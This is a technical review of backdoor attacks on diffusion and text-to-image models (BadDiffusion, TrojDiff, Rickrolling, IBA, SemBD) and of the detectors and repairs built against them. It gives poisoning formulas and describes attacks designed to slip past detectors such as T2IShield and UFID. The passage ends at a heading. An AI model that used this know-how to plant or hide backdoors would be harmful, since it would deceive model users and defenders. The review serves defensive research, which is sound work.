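The newest model in the defense tests is Qwen3-VL, released in 2025. Yang, Zhou and colleagues used its versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and CleanSight's supplement also includes a test on it. PurMM and the data filter by Rong, Huang and colleagues were tested on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. The cross-view framework has results only for OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2, all released in 2023. No model in these tests has more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the defenses work on the largest models now in use.

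## How is a trigger found in a diffusion model whose input is noise?

A defender can find the trigger by searching for a shift in the starting noise that the model either carries through its denoising steps or turns into near-identical images. In their developers' tests, the four main methods, Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion, detected nearly every backdoor that used a common trigger. But Elijah and TERD missed most backdoors when a later team tested them on more difficult triggers.

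### A shift in the starting noise

An ordinary diffusion model starts from noise that averages zero at every pixel. The attacker adds a fixed pattern $r$, such as a gray box or a stop sign, to this noise, so that it averages $r$ instead. The backdoored model then generates the attacker's chosen picture, such as a pink hat, regardless of the random part of the noise.

The attacker has to control the training, because the backdoor needs its own noising process. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, write the three best-known attacks in a common form. In BadDiffusion, the attack by Chou, Chen and Ho, a poisoned training example at step $t$ is

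$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r$$

Here $x_0$ is the target image. The first two terms are ordinary noising. The third adds more of the trigger as the image fades, until only noise with mean $r$ is left. The model learns to reverse this process, so each denoising step removes a little of the trigger and adds a little of the target.

TrojDiff multiplies $r$ by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ instead, and can also shrink the noise so that a trigger can cover the whole image. The attack works only if the attacker also switches the model to a special denoising procedure. VillanDiffusion extends BadDiffusion to other types of diffusion model and to faster samplers, which generate an image in fewer steps.

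All three attacks need a way to get the trigger into the model's input. An attacker can't do this if the service draws its own noise and accepts no input from users. The risk is greater for models that fill in damaged images, because the user supplies the image. An and colleagues note that BadDiffusion also works on these models, with the trigger on the damaged image.

### Searching for a shift that the model preserves

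Elijah, the method by An and colleagues, looks for a shift that survives from one denoising step to the next. Generation starts at step $T$ and counts down. The first step computes

$$x_{T-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\left(x_T-\frac{1-\alpha_T}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}}\,F(x_T,T)\right)+\text{fresh noise}$$

where $F$ is the network's noise prediction and $\alpha_T$, a number slightly below 1, sets how much noise the step removes. Suppose the starting noise has an average of $\tau$. The average should still be about $\tau$ after one step, because the trigger fades only gradually. Since $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}$ is almost 1, taking averages on both sides gives

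$$\mathbb{E}[F]\approx\frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_T}}{1-\alpha_T}\,\tau=\frac{\tau}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\approx\frac{\tau}{2}$$

The network must therefore predict about half the trigger on average, on top of the random noise. Elijah searches for a shift with this property by minimizing

$$L(\tau)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[F(\epsilon+\tau,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\|,\qquad\lambda=0.5$$

The same condition should hold at later steps, but the defender would have to run the model to get its half-finished images. At step $T$ these images are just random noise, so Elijah uses only that step and needs no images. An and colleagues chose 0.5 by trying values between 0 and 1. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, later derived a formula for BadDiffusion that gives about the same value at the first step.

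To illustrate the search, suppose an image has one pixel and the trigger shifts the input by 6. At the first step the input is almost pure noise, so a clean network can return the input $x$ as its prediction of the noise. A backdoored network does the same for inputs below 3. Inputs above 3 almost always carry the trigger, and for these it returns $x-3$, which is the noise plus half the trigger.

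| Shift tried | Half the shift | Clean network: average output | Loss | Backdoored network: average output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The real trigger brings the loss to zero only for the backdoored network. (So does a shift of 3, where half the inputs activate the backdoor, so a search may recover only part of a trigger.)

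A shift of zero also gives a loss of zero for both networks. An and colleagues don't discuss this, but two features of Elijah reduce the problem. First, the search starts from a random value between 0 and 1 for each color value of each pixel. For a color image of 32 × 32 pixels, that start is at a distance of about 32 from zero, so the search may reach a real trigger first. Second, Elijah classifies the model by the images the model generates, not by the loss. If the search ends at zero, those images are ordinary and varied whether or not the model has a backdoor, so Elijah correctly passes a clean model but misses the backdoor in a backdoored one.

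### Judging and repairing the model by its images

Elijah generates 16 images from noise with the recovered trigger and computes two numbers. The first is the average distance between pairs of images,

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\,\|x_i-x_j\|$$

which is small if the images are all nearly the same. The second is total variation, which measures how much neighboring pixels differ. A target picture is usually smooth, while a clean model given shifted noise tends to produce poor, noisy images. A classifier trained on other clean and backdoored models then makes the decision. A defender with only clean models can instead set a threshold that flags 5% of them.

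An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on every attack, even though it was trained on examples from other attacks. The thresholds were 92% to 100% accurate.

To repair a model, Elijah keeps a frozen copy $F_f$ and trains the model to treat triggered noise as the copy treats ordinary noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|F(\epsilon+\tau)-F_f(\epsilon)\|+\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|F(\epsilon)-F_f(\epsilon)\|+L_{\text{clean}}$$

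The second term keeps the behavior on ordinary noise unchanged, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual training loss on clean images. Without $L_{\text{clean}}$, 20 updates were enough to disable the original trigger, but a new search found another trigger that still produced the target. The suspect model can generate the clean images itself from ordinary noise, and these worked as well as real images.

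The repair lowered the ASR to zero for all but one type of model, where it fell by 96%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the ASR close to 100%. The repair changed image quality little. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose by 3% on average.

An and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One suppressed the shift at the first step during training, and the other trained the shift only in later steps, which Elijah doesn't examine. Neither produced a working backdoor, because the shift has to pass through the first step to reach the second.

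### Judging the recovered trigger itself

Mo and colleagues object that the factor of 0.5 doesn't suit every attack. In TrojDiff, the network learns to predict only the random noise, so its average output contains none of the trigger and the right factor would be zero. They also state that the factor approaches 1 for BadDiffusion, but their own formula gives about 0.5, so the objection holds only for TrojDiff.

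Their method, TERD, avoids the factor. In all three attacks, the network's error on a triggered input is some multiple of the trigger, and the multiple depends on the step but not on the noise. Subtracting the errors for two noises $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ therefore cancels it. For a network that predicts noise, TERD minimizes

$$\big\|\,[F(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1]-[F(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\|_2-\lambda\|r\|_2$$

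where $x_t(\epsilon,r)$ is the noisy input built from noise $\epsilon$ and trigger $r$, and $\lambda$ is now a small weight. The last term rewards larger triggers, to keep the search away from zero.

Building $x_t$ requires the target image, which the defender doesn't have. TERD gets around this in two stages:

1. **Estimation.** It uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where hardly any of the image is left, and puts random noise in place of the target.
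2. **Refinement.** It generates a picture from the current trigger in ten quick steps and uses that as the target. The loss now covers both the noisiest and the least noisy steps.

The refinement stage improves the trigger only if the estimation stage has found a rough version of it. With estimation alone, TERD's classifier detected 89% of the backdoored models but wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean ones. With refinement alone, it detected 78% and flagged no clean models.

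TERD then tests the trigger instead of the images. It measures how much noise centered on $r$ differs from ordinary noise, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both have the same spread, the divergence at pixel $i$ is $r_i^2/2$, and TERD takes the mean and variance of this value over all pixels. For example, in an image of 100 pixels, a patch that shifts four pixels by 2 gives a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.15. A faint pattern that shifts every pixel by 0.5 gives a mean of 0.125 and a variance of zero. Patches can therefore be detected by their variance, and patterns spread over the image by their mean. A defender who has only clean models for reference flags any model whose mean or variance is more than three standard deviations above the clean models' average.

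This test assumes the search ends with a trigger near zero on a clean model. Mo and colleagues found that it does, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. The clean one-pixel network above makes the same error for every noise sample, so the first term is zero for any shift and the last term would push the trigger away from zero. The test works because real networks respond less regularly to inputs they weren't trained on.

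TERD can also check a single input by testing whether the noise is more probable under the trigger's distribution than under the ordinary one. This takes under 0.003 seconds. In tests on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, neither check made an error, and the same thresholds worked on larger images of faces. The search took 11 to 24 minutes per model, while training a model took 30 to 54 hours.

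An adaptive attacker can shrink the trigger so that triggered noise looks almost like ordinary noise. The TrojDiff attack partly evaded the TERD defense when its trigger was a tenth of the usual size, but the overlap between the two kinds of noise then visibly damaged the images that the model generated from ordinary noise.

### Making the images alike, then pruning

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, make no assumption about the network's output at any step. They look for a shift $r$ that makes the finished images alike:

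$$\ell_s(r)=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is CLIP's embedding of image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. DECREE uses the same average similarity to scan encoders, but Diff-Cleanse has to run the whole generation process each time it adjusts the trigger. This took between two and eight minutes per model.

Clean diffusion models also have natural backdoors, which are shifts that make every image come out as similar noise or a plain color. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalizes images whose entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are, is extremely high or low. Without this penalty, its accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 51% and 75%. Diff-Cleanse flags a model if the recovered trigger makes at least half of the images nearly identical, so it needs no other models for comparison.

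Diff-Cleanse was 97% to 100% accurate on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. The tests included TrojDiff backdoors whose target was a whole class, such as horses, instead of one picture. The images these backdoors produce differ from one another, so Jiang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold for them, which a defender wouldn't know to do.

To repair the model, Diff-Cleanse estimates how much each channel (a group of weights that together detect one feature) matters for triggered noise and for ordinary noise. It deletes the 1% to 2% of channels with the largest difference and fine-tunes the rest on images the model itself generated. Pruning without the recovered trigger had to remove 5% to 13% of the channels to have the same effect. Diff-Cleanse's repair lowered the ASR by at least 89% in nine of ten groups of models and by 78% in the other, a group of TrojDiff models trained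 on faces. The repair also worked when the recovered trigger activated the backdoor only weakly.

Deleting whole channels was important because backdoors tended to return after fine-tuning when Jiang and colleagues set weights to zero instead. In one model, the target picture began to appear even without the trigger.

### Harder triggers

Elijah's results vary widely between teams. In Mo and colleagues' test, it caught 52% of BadDiffusion models, and for TrojDiff it flagged every model, including clean ones. Jiang and colleagues found it 100% accurate on BadDiffusion but only 50% to 62% accurate on two groups of VillanDiffusion models. The triggers it recovered almost never produced the target in any VillanDiffusion model. Both teams were promoting a competing method, but since they disagree about BadDiffusion, differences in their setups must also affect the results.

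Truong and Le compared Elijah and TERD with their own method, PureDiffusion, on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. They first used the attacks' default triggers, then patterns they chose to be hard to recover, such as warning signs and a large stop sign. The table gives the share of backdoored models each method detected with default and hard triggers.

| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
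|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89% → 25% | 96% → 12% | 100% → 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% → 16% | 93% → 65% | 100% → 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% → 8% | 89% → 6% | 100% → 76% |

Elijah and TERD can fail at the search itself. When the trigger was an 18-pixel stop sign and the target was a hat, the triggers they recovered never produced the hat in one type of model, while PureDiffusion's produced it 69% of the time. When the trigger was a picture of a house and the target was a cat, all three methods recovered triggers that worked at least 90% of the time. Truong and Le selected the hard triggers themselves, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for a random pattern. But an attacker can select triggers in the same way, so the result is still a serious problem for Elijah and TERD.

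PureDiffusion extends Elijah's condition from the first step to the first 50:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|F(x_t(\tau,\epsilon),t)-\lambda_t\tau\big\|_2^2,\qquad \lambda_t\approx\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big/\,\big(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}\big)$$

This formula for $\lambda_t$ applies to BadDiffusion, and the other attacks have their own. A defender who doesn't know the attack can plant a backdoor with any trigger in a copy of the model and measure $\lambda_t$ there, because Truong and Le found that the values hardly depend on the trigger. The defender still has to choose an attack to imitate. A second stage refines the estimated trigger with a loss like TERD's, which compares two noises. The search takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

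PureDiffusion flags a model if either the images or the recovered trigger looks suspicious, which makes it harder to evade than a single check. When the backdoor had three target pictures, the image check caught only 52% of the models, but the trigger check caught 97%. When the attacker made the trigger resemble ordinary noise, the image check caught 97% and the trigger check only 24%. Together, the checks caught at least 97% in each case.

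### A backdoor in a semantic subspace

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a kind of diffusion model that also learns to represent images. The model cuts an image into patches, summarizes each patch in 48 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), and adds noise to those numbers. The attack moves the summary of a triggered image to that of the target image. In the paper's test, TERD caught 85.1% of BadDiffusion models but only 6.7% of BadRSSD models, and Elijah caught 5% to 18%.

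Wang and colleagues say TERD fails because it searches for a pattern of pixels, while their backdoor works by aligning meanings in the PCA subspace and spreads its effect over many denoising steps.

The test doesn't establish this explanation. PCA is linear, so any shift in the 48 numbers is also a shift in pixels, and a search over pixels could in principle find it. A simpler reason for the failure is that TERD looks for one fixed shift in the starting noise, whereas BadRSSD's trigger is a patch on an input image. The shift BadRSSD applies is the difference between the target and the input image, so it changes with every input.

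BadRSSD applies the alignment when the model is in use as well as during training, so some of the attack may lie in the code that runs the model, where a scan of the network can't find it. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, but measured only the attack's success and the image quality, not whether TERD detected each altered version. Their results show that TERD can't be relied on for this kind of model, but are much weaker evidence that a semantic subspace hides a backdoor from trigger inversion in general.

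### Small models and fixed targets

Most of the models in these tests generate 32 × 32 pixel images, and the largest generate faces at 256 × 256. Nearly all are unconditional, meaning they take no prompt. None of the four defenses looks for trigger words, so a text-to-image model needs separate checks for those.

Most of the backdoors also produce one fixed picture, which makes them easier to find. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse would have much less similarity to detect if an attacker chose varied images with a common style or a hidden logo. TERD's check of the trigger doesn't depend on similar images, but its refinement stage assumes that the trigger leads to one particular picture.

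None of the four teams tested generators that predict a velocity instead of noise. Elijah's factor of 0.5 is derived from a noise-predicting step, so a defender would have to derive a new factor for a velocity-predicting model. Diff-Cleanse's search uses only the finished images, so it should need less change, as long as the defender can compute gradients through the whole generation process.

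## Can a text-to-image model's trigger prompts be detected?

A detector can usually recognize a prompt with a conspicuous trigger, such as a rare character or an out-of-place word, by watching how the model turns the prompt into an image. Triggers that consist of a sentence's grammar or meaning are much harder to detect. Newer detectors learn how image generation normally proceeds instead of looking for one specific trace, but the developers of the most accurate one tested it only on conspicuous triggers.

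Attackers can place the backdoor in any part of the model that handles the prompt, as shown in the overview in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Rickrolling the Artist alters the text encoder so that a prompt with a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, gets nearly the same embedding as a prompt chosen by the attacker. BadT2I fine-tunes the model, including its denoising network, on poisoned image-caption pairs. EvilEdit uses a formula to rewrite the matrices that feed the prompt into cross-attention, so it needs no training. MasqLoRA and the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion hide the backdoor in a LoRA, a common type of small add-on file that stores compact changes to the model's weights. Users download such files to teach a model a new character or style, a practice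 called personalization.

### Attention maps that look alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, looked for triggers in the cross-attention maps. With an ordinary prompt, the map for "beach" covers the beach and the map for "man" covers the man. With a trigger in the prompt, the maps of all the words take on the shape of the trigger's map. The team's explanation is that the trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own picture. The formula for the maps shows one way this can happen:

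$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $Q$ holds one vector for each image region, $K$ holds one for each token, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. The softmax turns each region's scores into weights that sum to 1. The vectors in $K$ come from the text encoder's output, so tokens with nearly the same output vector have nearly the same map. A backdoored text encoder makes the token vectors alike, which is the side effect AMDET searches for. VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged, and its maps match less closely, with similar shapes but different strengths.

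T2IShield averages each map over 50 denoising steps and then applies one of two tests. The simpler test measures how far the maps are from their average $\bar M$:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\|_F$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It flags the prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. Suppose an image has four regions and a prompt has three words:

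| Word | Map, ordinary prompt | Map, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| $F$ | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The covariance test keeps more detail. It compresses each map to 20 numbers and computes a matrix of how these numbers vary together from word to word. A linear classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts then uses the logarithm of this matrix to classify the prompt as clean or triggered.

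In the original tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the simpler test caught 97.8% of Rickrolling prompts and 95.8% of VillanDiffusion prompts. Its precision was 92.5% for Rickrolling but only 66.1% for VillanDiffusion. If half the prompts in each test were clean, the simpler test flagged about 8% of the clean prompts in the Rickrolling test and about half of those in the VillanDiffusion test, where the covariance test flagged roughly 23%. The covariance test's F1 score averaged 88.9% over both attacks, compared with 86.5% for the simpler test.

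To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, T2IShield splits the prompt in half and generates an image from the first half. If CLIP rates this image as similar to the full prompt's image, the trigger is probably in that half, and the search splits it again. Otherwise it tries the second half, and if neither half reproduces the image, it treats the flag as a false alarm. This search had an F1 score of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt. It assumes that one half contains the whole trigger after each split, so if a trigger needs both "beautiful" and "cat" and the split falls between them, T2IShield would clear the prompt.

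The repair step uses an existing method for editing concepts in image generators. Of the two methods tested, Refact worked better. It changes the text encoder so that the trigger has the same representation as an empty prompt. This lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of 16 triggers from 97% to 1%, and the images became similar to those from prompts without the trigger. UCE, which edits cross-attention instead, lowered the ASR to 20% but left the images corrupted, so the ASR alone overstates how well it repaired the model.

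### Changing the prompt

UFID needs only black-box access. It makes 15 variations of a prompt, generates an image from each, and measures how similar the images are. A trigger can force the same picture every time, so UFID flags prompts whose images vary too little. In a test by Wang and colleagues, generating the images took 47 seconds per prompt, compared with about three seconds for T2IShield. UFID had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion in that test, but only 0.70 for BadT2I and 0.53 for EvilEdit, probably because the last two backdoors can replace a single object, such as a dog, while the rest of the picture still follows the prompt.

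NaviT2I, a 2025 detector, requires white-box access. It masks one token at a time and measures how much the model's neuron activity changes in the early denoising steps, relative to how much the prompt's meaning changes. Masking an invisible character should have little effect on either, so a large change in activity is suspicious. NaviT2I flags the prompt if one token stands out by more than a threshold set using clean prompts.

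Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the detector NaviT2I caught at least 96% of the triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and a personalization attack. It caught 68.6% for Rickrolling and 22.2% for EvilEdit, whose trigger can be an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful cat". On a model without a backdoor, it flagged 9.8% of prompts.

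### Triggers made of grammar

The four researchers who developed T2IShield also developed IBA, an attack to evade it. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Trigger without Trace*, describes how IBA uses a sentence structure as the trigger. The attack responds to sentences built like "The child at the table drew on paper", but not to "The child drew on paper at the table".

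The attacker removes UFID's signal by training the text encoder to behave normally after small changes to the sentence. Most of UFID's variations therefore no longer contain the trigger, and their images differ as they should. To remove T2IShield's signal, the attacker adds a training penalty for differences between the attention maps of clean and triggered prompts, measured with the same kind of covariance matrix that T2IShield uses. Without the penalty, T2IShield's simpler test caught nearly every triggered prompt.

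With the penalty, IBA still had an attack success rate of 97.5%. The detectors flagged its triggered prompts less often than they flagged ordinary prompts on a model without a backdoor. T2IShield's two tests flagged 3% and 0.5% of the triggered prompts, compared with 9.6% and 6.3% of the ordinary ones. UFID flagged 0.75% of the triggered prompts and 15.4% of the ordinary ones.

The same researchers then looked for a trace that IBA had not removed. Their Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) follows the attention maps over time, particularly the map of the marker that ends the prompt. This marker summarizes the whole text. In an ordinary generation, attention moves from the marker to the important words during the early steps, so its map changes quickly. In a triggered one, it changes more slowly. The simpler version, DAA-I, computes

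$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\Big[\Delta_L^j-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\neq L}\Delta_i^j\Big],\qquad \Delta_i^j=\big\|M_i^{j+1}-M_i^j\big\|_F$$

where $L$ is the end marker, $t$ is the first step examined and $s$ sets how many steps follow. A low value means that the marker's map changes slowly compared with those of the other tokens. The other version, DAA-S, also models how the maps influence one another, using a system of differential equations. Both need white-box access but only the first few steps of generation, so a check takes less than half a second.

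DAA-S had an AUROC of 0.975 for IBA, 0.80 for EvilEdit and 0.61 for BadT2I. Wang and colleagues chose its settings and threshold using triggered prompts from the same attacks, though with different triggers. A defender would not have such prompts. In an adaptive test, they modified EvilEdit to leave the end marker out of its edit. The AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the attack success rate also fell, from 80% to 56%.

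### Triggers made of meaning

SemBD, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a meaning as its trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The attacker edits the cross-attention matrices using 11 paraphrases of the trigger, so that the model responds to each as it would to a prompt the attacker chose. A second training term keeps the model's behavior normal when part of the meaning is missing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor worked on all 100 new paraphrases, but on only 3% of prompts with part of the meaning missing. T2IShield's search and NaviT2I's word-by-word check have no definite target because no single word is the trigger.

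The target is also a scene with several things in it, such as an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars. This spreads attention over different parts of the image.

| Detector | SemBD prompts flagged | Prompts flagged on a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% |

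Only T2IShield's simpler test flagged SemBD prompts much more often than ordinary ones. When Chen and colleagues used a target with a single object, T2IShield's two tests caught 100% and 98% of the triggered prompts, so the complex target scene hides the attack from these tests. NaviT2I still caught only 34%, and UFID 16%. The study did not include DAA.

### Scaling the attention

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the model instead of only observing it. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

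$$R^\lambda=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

Here $V$ holds the information that each token contributes to the image. A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly, and a factor above 1 concentrates it. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 for the same region. The first token gets 73% of the attention, and a factor of 7 raises its share to 99.9%. With scores of 8 and 1, it already gets 99.9%, so the same factor has almost no effect. A trigger that changes the tokens' relative scores therefore also changes how attention responds to scaling.

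SET uses five factors between 0.2 and 20 and records how much the cross-attention output changes in each of the first five denoising steps. A small network turns these measurements into a vector. Using 1,000 clean prompts, SET then trains this network and finds a radius $R$ by minimizing

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \|z_i-c\|^2-R^2\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for clean prompt $i$, $c$ is the center of the clean vectors, $N$ is the number of clean prompts, and $\nu$ sets the share of them that may fall outside the radius. SET flags any prompt outside it. The defender needs white-box access but no triggered prompts.

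Li, Li and colleagues compared the AUROC of six detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.450 | 0.055 |
| UFID | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
| DAA-S | 0.960 | 0.820 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
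| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 |

SET had the best average AUROC, 0.951, but its threshold worked less well than that score suggests. For IBA, it classified only 64.9% of the prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings. With 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the AUROC fell to 0.618, and with 1,200 it fell to 0.445. Examining only the third step, instead of the first five, lowered the AUROC to 0.420. A detector that has learned a stable pattern should not fail when given 200 more clean prompts. A defender without triggered prompts also cannot find out that 1,000 is the right number.

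A theorem in the paper shows that clean and triggered prompts respond differently to factors very close to 1, provided that their average sensitivities differ. This gives little reassurance, because the theorem assumes most of what a defender would want to know, and SET uses factors far from 1.

Results for the older detectors vary widely between papers. UFID's AUROC for Rickrolling was 0.374 in this comparison but 0.98 in the DAA tests. DAA-S scored 0.973 for BadT2I in this comparison but 0.61 in the DAA tests. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. DAA works better on long prompts, and this comparison used captions from MS-COCO, which are usually short. For EvilEdit, the triggered prompts were all about cats and the clean ones were random, so a detector could have reacted to the subject instead of the trigger.

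### Learning how denoising normally proceeds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train a network to predict each step of an ordinary generation. Their detector, NDDL, summarizes every denoising step in a vector $r_t$ with three kinds of measurements:

- **Cross-attention:** how concentrated and complex the maps are, how much attention each token gets, and how much the attention heads differ.
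- **The unfinished image:** its size in each channel, its mix of coarse and fine detail, how fast it is changing, and whether that change is speeding up or turning.
- **The predicted noise:** its size, spread, mix of coarse and fine detail, and rate of change.

The predictor $G$ takes $r_t$ and the step number $t$ and estimates the change to the next step. It learns only from clean prompts. The error at each step is

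$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\big\|r_{t+1}-\big(r_t+G(r_t,t)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

where $d$ is the length of $r_t$. NDDL divides part of the generation into short windows, averages the error in each, and uses the highest average as the anomaly score. If two of three windows have an average error of 0.1 and the third has 0.4, the score is 0.4, whereas an average over all three would be only 0.2. A window of five steps worked well, and the middle of the generation was the most informative part. NDDL flags a prompt if its score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for clean prompts.

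To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with filler words such as "the", "some" and "with". For word $i$ of prompt $p$, it computes

$$C_i=S(p)-\underset{v}{\mathrm{median}}\ S\big(p^{(i\to v)}\big)$$

where $S$ is the anomaly score and $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt with filler word $v$ in place of word $i$. A large drop in the score means that the word was probably part of the trigger. NDDL first discards any filler words that noticeably change the scores of clean prompts. Unlike T2IShield's search, this one keeps the rest of the prompt in place, so it can find each word of a longer trigger.

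The table shows the AUROC for five attacks, including STEBA, a 2026 attack whose trigger is the phrase "A Object:".

| Attack | NaviT2I, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NDDL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NDDL, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| EvilEdit | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| MasqLoRA | 0.918 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Rickrolling | 0.891 | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| STEBA | 0.804 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

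On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL identified every word of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger. On Stable Diffusion XL, the figures were 98.2% and 84.3%.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the older denoising network with a transformer, and Li, Liu and colleagues tested only the Rickrolling attack on it. NDDL's AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.825 for NaviT2I. NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, and it recovered the whole trigger in 87.5% of cases.

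All three kinds of measurement seem necessary. For BadT2I, each kind alone gave an AUROC of about 0.6, while all three together gave 0.992. An attacker would therefore have to hide more than the attention maps. However, Li, Liu and colleagues did not test IBA, SemBD or an attack designed to evade NDDL.

### Unusual prompts that are harmless

A detector that relies on one anomaly is easy to understand, but an attacker can also see what to remove. The attacker can even overcorrect. The covariance test's AUROC of 0.055 for IBA means that triggered prompts nearly always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.945, but a defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know to reverse it. A model of normal behavior avoids this problem because it flags departures in either direction.

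Its weakness is that "normal" means similar to the clean prompts it learned from. NDDL's theory makes this clear. If the predictor's error is never more than $\eta$, and the trigger shifts a step by $\delta$, then

$$\text{error on a clean prompt}\le\eta,\qquad \text{error on a triggered prompt}\ge\|\delta\|-\eta$$

The two are always distinguishable when $\|\delta\|$ is more than $2\eta$. But $\eta$ must cover every clean prompt, including kinds the predictor has never seen. A prompt in another language, a single word or a long list of names could produce a large error without any trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by Stable Diffusion users, so their results don't show how often NDDL flags very different prompts.

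IBA would be a useful test of whether a detector flags prompts only because they are unusual, since its trigger is a sentence structure that is rare in DiffusionDB. A tester would have to run the same sentences through a clean model and check that the detector doesn't flag them.

Detectors that look for a fixed anomaly also raise false alarms, at rates of 5% to 19% on clean models, and they can do worse on a damaged model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, NaviT2I caught 83% of IBA prompts, but its accuracy of 49.5% on an equal mix of clean and triggered prompts implies that it also flagged about 84% of the clean ones. These false alarms may have occurred because their copy of IBA had noticeably degraded the model's ordinary images.

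SemBD poses a more basic problem for NDDL because it trains the model to process a triggered prompt as a clean model would process the attacker's prompt. If it did this perfectly, the denoising would be normal for the attacker's prompt, and a predictor of normal denoising would find no anomaly. Real attacks may imitate the clean model less exactly. Rickrolling also imitates the attacker's prompt, by copying its embedding, but NDDL still detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on all three versions of Stable Diffusion.

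## Can a backdoored text-to-image model be made safe to use?

Rewording every prompt can often keep a backdoor in a text-to-image model from activating, and a provider who has one prompt containing the trigger can often repair the model. Neither approach stops every attack researchers have tried. Disabling the trigger may also leave other damage, because a backdoored text encoder can distort images even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

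### Changing every prompt

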